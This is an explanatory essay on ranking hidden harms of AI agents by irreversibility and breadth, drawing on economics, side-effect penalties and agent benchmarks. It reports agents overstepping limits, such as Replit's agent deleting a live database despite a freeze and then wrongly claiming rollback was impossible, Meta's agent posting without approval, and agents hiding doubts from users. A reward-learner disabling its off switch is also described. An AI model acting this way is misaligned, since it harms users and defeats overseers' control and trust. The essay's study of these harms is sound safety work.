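# Ranking hidden harms by irreversibility, scale and detectability when designing AI agents

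## Hidden harms and why they are ranked at the design stage

AI agents are programs, usually with a large language model at their core, that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. They edit files, send messages, run code and spend money. Designers can list the ways an agent might do harm, but they then have to decide which to deal with first. This is hardest for harms that nobody sees in testing or the first weeks of use.

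A small case from September 2026 illustrates such a harm. Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, gave three commercial agents the same 170 office-editing tasks. In one task, an agent called WorkBuddy updated a workbook and delivered the right values, but according to the person who ran the test, it replaced an AVERAGE formula with a plain number. The number was correct that day, but it will not update when somebody adds next month's rows, and the sheet will look the same as before. In another task, the same agent changed a deadline to 30 days after acceptance, as the user had asked, but left out the accompanying requirement for a compliant invoice.

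These are single cases, but other researchers have found the same kind of damage. *DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) checked the internal structure of edited files as well as their text, because a broken formula or outline may not show on the page. The best set-up passed 67% of 210 tasks, though many of the failures were more ordinary.

### Terms

A harm is a setback to people, institutions or the environment. In the workbook case, the harm is what results when somebody relies on the stale figure, such as a budget that is too small. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, though it can exist in a system for years without hurting anybody. The hazard in this case is the agent's tendency to overwrite formulas with values.

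Probability is the chance that a harm occurs within a stated period or number of uses. Severity is how bad the harm would be for those it affects. A risk register lists each identified harm with its ratings. A hidden harm is one that ordinary testing and early use are unlikely to show because it is slow, rare, thinly spread, hard to trace to its cause, or some combination of these.

### Why a harm stays hidden

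Slow harms build up over more steps than a test usually covers. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models edit real documents from 52 professional domains and then reverse each edit, so a perfect model would return the original. The three best models, all from early 2026, had lost between 3% and 6% of the content after two edits and about 25% on average after twenty. The short test was also a poor guide to which model to pick. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were within a point of each other after two edits and almost 16 points apart after twenty. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test, so the 25% figure is not an estimate for everyday office work. The notes add that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised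 tools.

Laban and colleagues looked at the individual runs behind those averages and found that the loss was mostly sudden rather than steady, with about 80% of it coming from a few rounds in which a document lost ten points or more. For the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.5% of runs had such a round within the first two edits and 38.1% had one within twenty. A tester who stopped after two edits would usually have seen nothing wrong, as much because large losses are rare as because damage builds up slowly.

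A rare harm can be very loud when it comes. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* describes how a coding agent reportedly erased the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses, along with all the backups, in nine seconds. Customers noticed immediately. Before that day, though, a test would have had to combine a credential mismatch, an access token stored elsewhere in the system, no limit on what the token could do and no confirmation prompt. (The founder, Jer Crane, took a different view of the odds: he thought the infrastructure had made the event inevitable.)

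Other harms stay hidden because each person bears so little of them. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, studied cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. She notes that some harms, such as the effect on education of relying too much on AI, rarely occur as separate incidents. If a student learns slightly less because an agent drafted an essay, neither the student nor the teacher has anything to report. The loss would appear only in a comparison across many students.

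People may notice damage at once and still miss where it came from. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* describes a case from March 2026 in which an in-house agent posted a technical answer on an internal forum without the approval of the employee who had prompted it. The answer was partly wrong, a second employee acted on it, and for almost two hours engineers had access to company and user data they were not cleared to see. Meta's spokesperson said that the agent had only answered a question, and that an engineer who knew better or ran other checks would have avoided the problem. An organisation that records such an event as human error will leave it out of its register of harms from agents.

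*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues wrote at OpenAI when GPT-4 was current, gives an invented example in which a user asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The model's developer, the company that deployed the agent, the user and the airline could each have prevented the purchase, so each can blame the others.

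### Why a list needs an order

Croy (1996) points out in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that developers cannot put all their resources into finding and correcting errors, so they have to choose how much to use and where. Time and money are limited, and so is design freedom, because most protections take away something the user wanted. For example, an agent that asks for approval before editing each cell will rarely corrupt a workbook, but few people will use it.

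The entries on a list can also differ greatly in importance. On the easiest tasks in Wu and Wu's benchmark, OpenAI's Codex made the requested change in all 50 files but failed the full check in eight. In all eight, a hidden worksheet had become visible. Wu and Wu do not take that as evidence that the workbooks were unusable. A team would waste effort by giving this fault as much attention as a missing payment condition.

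If the overwritten formula ranks high, the designers can change the agent's goal so that a finished task means a workbook that still calculates correctly next month. They can change its permissions and require the user's approval before it overwrites a formula. They can add a test, as Wu and Wu did when they built a file with a typed value in place of a required formula to confirm that their checker would reject it. They can have monitoring software flag every formula that turns into a constant. They can also decide not to build the feature, or keep the agent away from payroll and accounts. Shavit and colleagues recommend similar measures, including approval requirements, safe default behaviours, automatic monitoring and a way to interrupt the agent. Designers may apply none of these measures to a harm that ranks low.

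### The Collingridge dilemma

The timing of the ranking matters because of a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In a sentence that Evgeny Morozov quotes in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive and slow.

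Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908, as Croy retells it, people could easily have changed the car's design and use, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Decades later the effects were plain, but the car was very hard to change. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Other technologies grow up around the first one, so changing it means changing them too. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) relates entrenchment to what economists call lock-in.

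Like other technologies, an AI agent becomes harder to change as people come to depend on it, but this happens faster. Before release, its designers can change its goals and what it must refuse by revising a specification and training or configuring the model to match. After release, customers build routines around its behaviour, and other software relies on its outputs. Hidden harms make the problem worse because ordinary use reveals them slowly, while dependence on the agent grows at its usual pace. This is the main reason to rank hidden harms before specifying the agent's goals and values. A team that ranks them later can still add filters and warnings, but it will find the goal itself hard to change.

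Early rankings can be criticized as guesswork, and Croy makes a similar objection to Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Keeping decisions correctable costs money. Croy argues that if nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring for it either, or known whether the coming mistakes would be serious enough to justify the expense. By this reasoning, a developer in complete ignorance might as well choose at random.

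Collingridge held that one can judge how flexible a system is without forecasting how it will fare in the world. Croy replies that flexibility is worth its drawbacks only if the mistakes turn out to be bad, and judging that takes a forecast. For agents, Collingridge seems right about some ratings and Croy about others. Designers can tell from the design whether a deletion leaves a backup or whether a second person sees a payment before it goes out, but they have to forecast how often the agent will delete the wrong file and how many firms will depend on it by then.

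Ignorance is also seldom complete. Croy's own example is that people in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, argues that new technologies often do harm through familiar mechanisms, and that most of the big successes in environmental and safety regulation over the previous forty years dealt with harms of this type. The difficult cases were those in which the mechanism was not yet known. Chlorofluorocarbons, for example, were already in large-scale use when Molina and Rowland worked out in the 1970s that they destroy stratospheric ozone.

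Agents present both situations. Auditors and security staff have long experience of corrupted files, leaked data and unauthorised payments. Much less is known about harms that depend on how people change their behaviour around agents, and for that reason the same article places AI among the loosely defined technologies whose risks are hardest to know in advance.

Past cases give designers limited help with hidden harms. Collingridge thought, as Genus and Stirling point out, that experience with a class of similar decisions could help people avoid big mistakes. The AI Incident Database, which had more than 1,200 entries by October 2025, offers such experience, but mostly of harms that were not hidden. It relies on press reports, which Hoffmann says favour attention-grabbing events, and her method counts a case as AI harm only if the system's behaviour is directly linked to the damage. An early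 ranking is therefore better than a random order, though nobody has measured by how much, and a team should expect to revise the probability ratings first.

### Four criteria and ordinal scales

Collingridge considered a decision easy to correct if people could discover a mistake and then undo its harm, both quickly and cheaply. Of the four criteria below, detectability is close to the first part of this test, irreversibility is close to the second, and lock-in is close to what he called entrenchment.

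Irreversibility is the degree to which people cannot restore the earlier state, or can do so only with great effort or expense, or after a long time. Breadth is how many people or groups a harm reaches. Detectability is how likely a given test or monitoring method is to reveal a harm, and how soon. Lock-in is a state of institutions or values that sustains itself and becomes harder to leave the longer it lasts.

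Teams usually rate such criteria on an ordinal scale, one whose numbers give order only. Two points on a scale for irreversibility might read:

- 2: the user restores the file from a backup the same day.
- 4: the company recovers part of the data after months of work.

An outcome rated 4 is worse than one rated 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, and the step from 2 to 3 need not be the same size as the step from 3 to 4. The letters D and B would give the same information, and people would be less tempted to multiply them. Multiplying ratings causes trouble in the risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity, and in rules that merge several ratings into one order.

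## Rating irreversibility

People call a harm irreversible in several situations. Sometimes nobody can restore the earlier state. If an agent emails a patient's medical file to a stranger, no later action will make the stranger forget it. Sometimes people could restore the earlier state, but only with more money or time than they have, as when a company that has lost its order database tries to rebuild it from emails and bank statements. Sometimes the earlier state stays lost but something else makes up for it. For example, an airline that cancels a mistaken booking and keeps a small fee leaves the traveller almost as well off as before.

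A register that records only "reversible" or "irreversible" treats these cases alike. A graded rating keeps them apart:

| Grade | What people can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user reverses the effect at once and loses nothing | The agent moves a file to the trash |
| 2 | Routine work restores everything within about a day | The user restores the file from a backup the same day |
| 3 | The earlier state does not return, but a payment or correction of known cost makes up for it | The airline cancels a mistaken booking and keeps a fee |
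| 4 | Restoration is possible but slow, very costly or incomplete | The company recovers part of the data after months of work |
| 5 | Nobody can restore the earlier state, and nothing makes up for it | The agent publishes patients' records |

### Applying the grades

The order of the grades follows a scheme for classifying agents' tool calls from *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which was published with software to apply it. The five classes are no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. A state counts as restorable only if somebody recorded it in full, the party acting can write it back without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Many systems with an undo command fail one of these conditions. An audit log, for example, may record exactly what an agent changed without letting anyone change it back.

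Rating compensated harm as less severe than harm that is slowly reversed is a judgement call. A traveller who gets most of the fare back can book again the same day, whereas a company without its data may have to stop trading until the data is restored. The order is wrong when the owner has no substitute for what was lost. No refund replaces family photographs, so their permanent loss is grade 5 whatever the storage company pays. Waghmare and Sufi let the party behind the action decide whether to accept a substitute, but in a risk register the person harmed seems the better judge.

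Researchers also disagree about how to rate particular actions. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) call a sent email compensable, because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in their top class, because a backup cannot undo a disclosure. A correction fixes a wrong meeting time but not a leaked salary list, so designers should grade an action by its consequence rather than by the tool that performs it.

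The same consequence can be reversible or irreversible depending on the software. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that held unsaved text and then reopened them. In the versions they tested, text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a rich text editor was lost in all three.

Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 tools with AI help. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were higher. Some differences came from assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might have seen the change. Two careful raters can easily differ by a grade, so an entry should state its assumptions about which backup exists, who can use it and how long it lasts.

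Designers could also rank whole categories of harm, as *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) does. Of its eleven categories, it ranks environmental harm as the least reversible, followed by damage to infrastructure and then physical or medical harm. Financial and occupational harm comes last. Ranking by category is too coarse for a register. It places deaths below damage to infrastructure, apparently because the medical category also includes minor injuries that heal.

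Reversibility matters a great deal to utilitarians, who count how long the damage lasts, but much less in rights-based ethics, where a violation stays wrong even after someone repairs the damage. A team can respect both views by rating severity separately from irreversibility, so that a low irreversibility rating never excuses a serious harm.

### Option value

Economists have explained why irreversibility deserves weight beyond the size of the loss. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land when development is permanent and the benefits of preservation are uncertain. They showed that if people will learn more later, preservation has an extra value that ordinary expected benefits leave out, even for a decision-maker who does not mind risk. They called this quasi-option value. Henry (1974), in *Option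 Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, called the same kind of premium option value. OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis defines this premium as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to let its agent delete old customer records without approval. The permission would save 10 in each of two periods. It also has an even chance of causing an irreversible loss of 36 in the second period, and the company will learn at the end of the first period whether that loss is coming.

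- If the company acts now and cannot undo the step, the expected value is 10 + 10 − ½ × 36 = 2.
- If it waits and acts only on good news, it gives up the first period and gains 10 half the time, which is worth ½ × 10 = 5.
- If it acts now and can withdraw on bad news before the loss, it gets 10 in the first period and 10 half the time in the second, which is worth 10 + ½ × 10 = 15.

An analyst who asks only whether the expected benefits exceed the expected costs will compare 2 with 0 and recommend acting now, which would leave the company 3 worse off than waiting. The entire value of waiting, 5, comes from information. Without news, starting in the second period would be worth 10 − 18 = −8, so a company that had waited would never start.

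On the same figures, the company's best option without an undo function is to wait, which yields 5. An undo function would let it act now and gain 15, so it should be willing to pay up to 10 for one that works, as much as the permission saves in a whole period.

Acting now can be better than waiting even when the possible loss is permanent. If the chance of the loss is *p*, acting now is worth 20 − 36*p* and waiting is worth 10 − 10*p*. The company should therefore act now if *p* is below about 38% and wait if it is higher. The analyst who ignores what the company could learn by waiting would act now until *p* reached about 56%.

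Hidden harms are harder to handle because the two better options, having an undo function and waiting, both depend on learning of the problem in time. If the company has an undo function but only an even chance of noticing the problem before the loss, acting now is worth 8.5 instead of 15. If it never notices, the undo function adds nothing and the value falls back to 2. The company also learns nothing by waiting if the problem appears only in use. It would then learn more from a limited trial on records with a separate backup.

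The general result is secure when the choice is all or nothing, as in this example, but economists have found that it can fail when people choose how much to do. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from Resources for the Future, reports that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised. The effect can fail when people are very reluctant to give up benefits in one period for benefits in another. A company that needs this year's saving to stay in business may be in roughly that position.

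### The objection that caution is irreversible too

The main objection comes from the economist Robert Pindyck and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Pindyck points out that precaution also has irreversible costs, because money spent on protection often cannot be recovered. The OECD guidance makes a similar point about specialised equipment, such as fishing boats, that owners cannot easily convert to another use. Sunstein adds that every act is irreversible in some respect, since nobody gets the time back. The objection can be serious for AI agents. If a hospital delays an agent that follows up missed test results, some patients whom the agent would have saved may die, which is also a grade 5 harm.

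A graded scale answers most of Sunstein's point. An employee can't get back an afternoon spent on approval prompts, but another afternoon is a very good substitute, while nothing substitutes for the lost privacy of a medical file. This makes the rating less technical than it looked, because people have to judge what counts as a good substitute.

Pindyck's point is harder to dismiss. One reply is that a proper calculation already includes the losses from caution. In the worked case, the company that waits permanently loses the first period's 10, and waiting is still better. But if the permission saved more than 13 in the first period, acting now would be better.

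Another reply, from environmental economists, is that the two mistakes are unequal. A society that restricts pollution can allow it again later, but it cannot bring back a collapsed ecosystem. Likewise, a developer can remove an approval prompt in the next release. This argument seems right for most limits on an agent's permissions, but it is wrong for the hospital and for a company that abandons a product and lays off the team.

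The objection therefore defeats any rule that puts irreversible harms first regardless of what is lost in preventing them. It isn't a reason to stop rating irreversibility, but it suggests that a team should grade what each protection would destroy as well as the harm it prevents. For approval prompts and backups, the grade for what they destroy will usually be low.

### Penalties that an agent can compute

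People assign grades during design, but an agent may then take thousands of actions that nobody graded. Some researchers have tried to solve this by having the agent calculate how irreversible its own actions are. They describe the world as a set of states, reward the agent for doing its task, and subtract a penalty when an action closes off options.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from how easily an agent can get from state *x* to state *y*:

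$$R(x;y)=\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here π is a way of behaving, *N* is the number of steps it takes to reach *y*, and γ is a number at or just below 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already there, a little less if the way is long, and 0 if there is no way. The penalty compares the current state *s*ₜ with a baseline state *s*′ₜ:

$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

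The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states *S*. Suppose a small world has four states, all reachable if the agent does nothing, and a file exists in two of them. With γ = 1, moving the file to the trash incurs no penalty, because all four states remain reachable. Deleting the only copy makes the two states with the file unreachable, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. The agent's total reward is the task reward minus β times the penalty, where the designer chooses β. With a suitable β, an agent will walk around a vase to avoid breaking it but will still break eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

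Averaging over states solves a problem with simpler penalties. If the agent is penalized only for making the starting state unreachable, any permanent change brings the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of extra goals that have nothing to do with the task. For each goal *i*, *Q*ᵢ(*s*,*a*) is how much of it the agent could still achieve after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing:

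$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The division makes the penalty independent of the extra goals' units, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. These goals need not include the one the designers care about. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and five were enough to make the agent cautious in a small grid world. Their explanation is that an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many others.

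The penalty also counts increases in what the agent can achieve, because an agent that disables its off switch gains options, and a penalty on losses alone would let it do so. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing increases can also discourage changes that people want.

#### The choice of baseline

Both formulas need a baseline, and the obvious choices make the agent behave strangely. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that other people make. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the agent took a dish off a sushi conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it.

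If the baseline is instead the world in which the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase before it fell off the end of a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent was penalized for as long as the vase stayed intact. It collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

Turner and colleagues' solution was to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is then penalized once for each change and has no reason to reverse a rescue. This baseline misses delayed effects unless the agent also simulates what would happen next. The full version, which includes simulation, had the best final result in all five small tests, while a simpler learner without simulation disabled the off switch. The baseline also assumes that doing nothing is safe. Krakovna and colleagues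 give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing would crash the car and spill any coffee in it, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling the coffee itself.

A team that grades harms by hand has to choose a baseline too. For example, restoring a workbook to Monday's version is a good outcome only if nobody did useful work in it on Tuesday.

#### Developments since 2025

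The review *Low impact agency* (2023) places the two penalties in one family. Neither works unmodified for an office agent. Exact relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, which is impractical outside toy worlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) adds that such measures require the agent to observe the state of the world, and that advanced agents work in settings nobody can fully observe.

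*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the attainable-utility penalty but replaces the extra goals with overseers, which can be smaller language models or simple checks. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an action and their scores for a cautious default. The system adjusts its own caution after each action, raising λ if something went wrong and lowering it slightly if not. Under stated conditions, this keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes at or below a target the user sets. In tests on coding tasks and text games, the measured rates were close to the targets.

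This guarantee is weak for irreversible hidden harms. The system learns only from losses that somebody observes, so it cannot learn from harms that stay hidden. A target rate also allows some failures. That may be fine for badly formatted code, but if a patient database is published, a good record afterwards does not undo the harm.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) goes back to ratings that people write in advance. It gives each tool a reversibility score between 0 and 1, searches for a sequence of steps that would undo a planned action, and scores that sequence by its weakest step. A gate then blocks any action that scores below 0.80. The gate improved average task results in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain. The gains were mostly with weaker agents on airline tasks, and in retail one stronger model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. These results measure task completion,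 not how much harm the gate prevented.

Waghmare and Sufi tested their classes on recordings of 2,158 earlier agent runs. A simple rule that asks before any action that changes something would have stopped the harmful action in 18 of the 29 attacks they could trace. Their gate, which also tracks whether the agent has read data that it might leak, would have stopped all 29. Both would have asked users for approval about 1,900 times in the 1,209 harmless runs, so the finer classes did not save users any prompts. The finer classes caught more attacks only because of how they treated web pages.

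### Irreversible actions by agents

The best-known case dates from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, who runs the software-founder community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his public account, the agent deleted a live database of records on more than 1,200 executives after he had told it to freeze all changes. The agent then wrote that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

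This deletion was about grade 2 on the scale above, though the agent described it as grade 5. In the PocketOS case, a similar deletion was much worse because the agent reportedly erased the backups too. An agent can overestimate or underestimate how reversible its actions are, so designers should not rely on its description of what it has done.

Several groups have since measured how models treat irreversible steps. In Pochampally's *DelegationBench* (2026), ten models read pairs of short scenarios that differ in whether the user could undo the agent's action. In one pair, the agent either moves a thumbnail to the trash or deletes it permanently. All ten models chose to act in a smaller share of runs when the action was irreversible, with drops of 17 to 63 percentage points. Some pairs also differed in other ways, such as whether money was lost, so these figures are rough.

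The same models all stopped to ask the user less often when they were given tools and a task than when they were given a proposed action to judge. One model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A developer who tests an agent by asking what it would do will probably overestimate its caution.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes two such failures by Gemini 3 Flash. In one test, the model was told to archive a single file and then permanently delete everything in the documents folder, and it did so without asking. In another, it tried to transfer five million dollars, and the transfer failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

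The newest models are better at checking before an irreversible step, at least when the warning sign is visible. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, asked agents to take such a step, for example cancelling a flight reservation for a named customer. The search results showed one matching reservation but gave the total as two. Of 36 earlier agents, 23 went ahead in more than half of their runs. Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models always looked up the second reservation and never went ahead. But when the search returned one match and gave no hint of another, the same three models acted in at least 93% of runs. They had little way to know there was another match, and the remedy there is a search tool that lists every match.

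Zhao and colleagues also made the action reversible for 13 of the earlier agents by adding a restore tool and saying so in the description. Agents that had previously held back acted more often. Of the 12 that acted despite the reported second match, 11 told the user about it in half or fewer of the runs in which they acted. This is a small test of older models, but the problem is real for designers. An undo function makes agents more likely to act, and it protects users only if they learn of the doubt while they can still undo the action.

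Agents also need to know what they have already done. *UndoBench* (2026) tests recovery separately from ordinary competence and gives the example of a payment that goes through just before the connection drops. The agent receives no confirmation, tries again and charges the customer twice.

### Reversible steps on an irreversible path

The grades so far apply to single actions. Zhai and colleagues argue that if every action an agent has taken is exactly undoable, the user can change the instructions halfway through with almost no downside. That is true while nobody else is working on the same files. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a file, a person edited a different paragraph, and a rollback then restored the file as it was before the agent's edit. The rollback erased the person's work every time. A more careful method compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit,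 but when both edits were on the same line, it left the decision to a human.

The agent's edit was grade 1 when it happened and became harder to undo as somebody built on it. The overwritten formula from the office benchmark could also become harder to undo. On the first day, one click restores it. If managers then use the stale figure to set a budget and sign contracts, restoring the formula does not release them from the contracts.

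Approval for a small action can also carry over to riskier ones. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asked an agent to delete a file he had added that morning. When the agent asked for confirmation, he told it to just do it. The agent saved a note that this user prefers action over confirmation, "even for irreversible actions". The user could delete the note if he knew about it, but until he does, it applies to much riskier requests, such as removing the step that reapplies access rules to a company's storage. An agent without the note asked before removing that step and acted unsafely in none of ten runs.

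Corrections tend to have less effect the later they come in a task. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested how late in a long task clarifying the goal still helped. For details that decided the outcome, the latest clarification that made a statistically significant difference came 30% of the way through. Later ones may have helped a little without reaching significance.

Over years, the path can run through people's skills. A firm that hands its bookkeeping to an agent could take the work back in any month of the first year. Some years later the staff who understood the accounts have left, and the firm would have to hire and train new ones. No single month's decision was irreversible. (If such a state also sustains itself, it is a case of lock-in.)

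Scores for single steps miss how a series of reversible steps can become hard to undo. Kang and colleagues' rule gives a long series of perfectly reversible steps a perfect score, because it scores the series by its least reversible step. Relative reachability does better in principle, since with γ below 1 the agent is penalized slightly for every step that makes the way back longer. But the agent's model of the world would have to include the bookkeepers. It is more practical to give the whole series its own entry in the register and rate how reversible it will be when somebody is likely to notice. For the overwritten formula, that may be after the budget has been spent.

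## Rating breadth

Two harms can be equally hard to undo but affect very different numbers of people. If an agent overwrites a formula in a household budget, one family may overspend. If it does the same in a payroll template, every employee paid from that template may get the wrong amount.

### Counting the people affected

The usual way to estimate breadth is to multiply the number of people exposed by the share who would be affected. Designers rarely know either number exactly, so they should give each a low and a high value.

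Suppose 10,000 people use an agent to edit workbooks before sending them to others, and some of the workbooks have a hidden worksheet listing other people's salaries. Codex revealed a hidden worksheet in 8 of the 50 easiest tasks in the office-editing benchmark. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 29%. The other figures in this example are invented.

| Step | Low | High |
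|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share who send one such workbook in a year | 1% | 5% |
| Share of those workbooks in which the agent reveals the sheet | 8% | 29% |
| Users who leak a list | 8 | 145 |
| People on each list | 20 | 200 |
| People whose salaries leak | 160 | 29,000 |

A team that counted only users would put the figure at 145 or less. Nearly everyone harmed is a third party who never chose the agent, may not know it exists and cannot switch it off. Third parties also have no account through which to complain, so the developer is less likely to hear from them. Employees who must use the agent because their employer bought it fall between third parties and users who chose it. A register should count these three groups separately.

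The high estimate is about 180 times the low one, and the length of the lists contributes most to the gap. The team could narrow it by looking at a sample of workbooks, which is cheaper than running more tests on the agent. It may not need to, because if the low estimate for one harm is above the high estimate for another, their order on breadth is already settled. (The estimate also counts a person twice if two lists include them, and it is much harder to make when a harm is too rare to appear in tests.)

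### When copies fail together

Multiplying exposure by the share affected gives an average. The average describes a typical month well if errors occur independently, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose 1,000 firms each run a copy of the same payroll agent, and each copy has a 1% chance of underpaying the staff in any month. On average, 10 firms underpay their staff each month, whether the copies' errors are independent or shared. If the errors are independent, the number will be between 4 and 16 in about 19 months out of 20, and the chance of 30 or more is below one in a million. If all copies share one error, no firm underpays its staff in 99 months out of 100, and all 1,000 firms do in the other month.

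A software supplier can help ten firms correct their payroll, but probably not 1,000 in the same week. The shared error is also harder to find beforehand, since a year-long trial would have an 89% chance of showing no failure. Once it happens, though, people will notice it sooner than scattered errors, and the developer can repair every copy with one fix. Correlated errors are therefore most dangerous when the harm is irreversible and even a quick fix comes too late.

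Most real cases fall between these extremes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the standard formula. If *N* copies have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the variance of the total is 1 + (*N* − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent copies. Dividing *N* by the same factor gives the effective number of independent copies. For the payroll agent:

| Correlation between copies | Average firms per month | Standard deviation | Effective number of copies |
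|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 70 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 | 1 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which a small trial would hardly detect, more than triples the standard deviation.

The same study measured correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 when a single model answered the same question repeatedly. At those values, 1,000 copies are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Copies that work on different payrolls will usually be less correlated, until they all encounter the same trigger, such as a new tax rule. Designers should therefore look for inputs that every copy receives at about the same time.

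#### Correlated errors across different models

Researchers call the widespread use of one system algorithmic monoculture. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off, because their failures coincide. Having firms use different models helps less than one might expect.

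*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random guessing. On a harder set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

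Newer studies have found the same pattern. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and measured how far shared wrong answers exceeded chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The excess was 0.167 for the pairs of models whose writing was most alike in structure and 0.086 for the least alike, so choosing dissimilar models roughly halved the excess. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested leading models as judges of other models' answers. The errors of judges from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 for two judges from Google's Gemini family.

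A vote among models may not help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly.

Attackers can exploit errors that several AI models share. Coding models sometimes tell users to install software packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register the invented name and publish malware under it. Churilov (2026) tested five models in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* and found 104 package names that all five had invented. The models came from four companies, so one malicious package could reach customers of all four.

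Many failures are still specific to one model. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) collected 1,047 questions on which a meeting assistant had failed, and only 11.8% of them caused all five models tested to fail.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question these measurements. Two models may both fail a question simply because it is hard. When Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty in the two question sets that Kim and colleagues had used, the excess correlation shrank greatly and, for some pairs, became slightly negative. But they also found that this method can hide real similarity. If all the models in a sample share a weakness, the method counts the affected questions as hard. For example, OpenAI's models looked uncorrelated when analysed alone but correlated when other companies' models were added. Jo and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

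This dispute matters less for estimating breadth than it seems. If every payroll agent fails on the same difficult tax rule, the same employees go unpaid whatever the cause. The cause does matter for the remedy, because switching to a different model will not help if the rule is difficult for every model.

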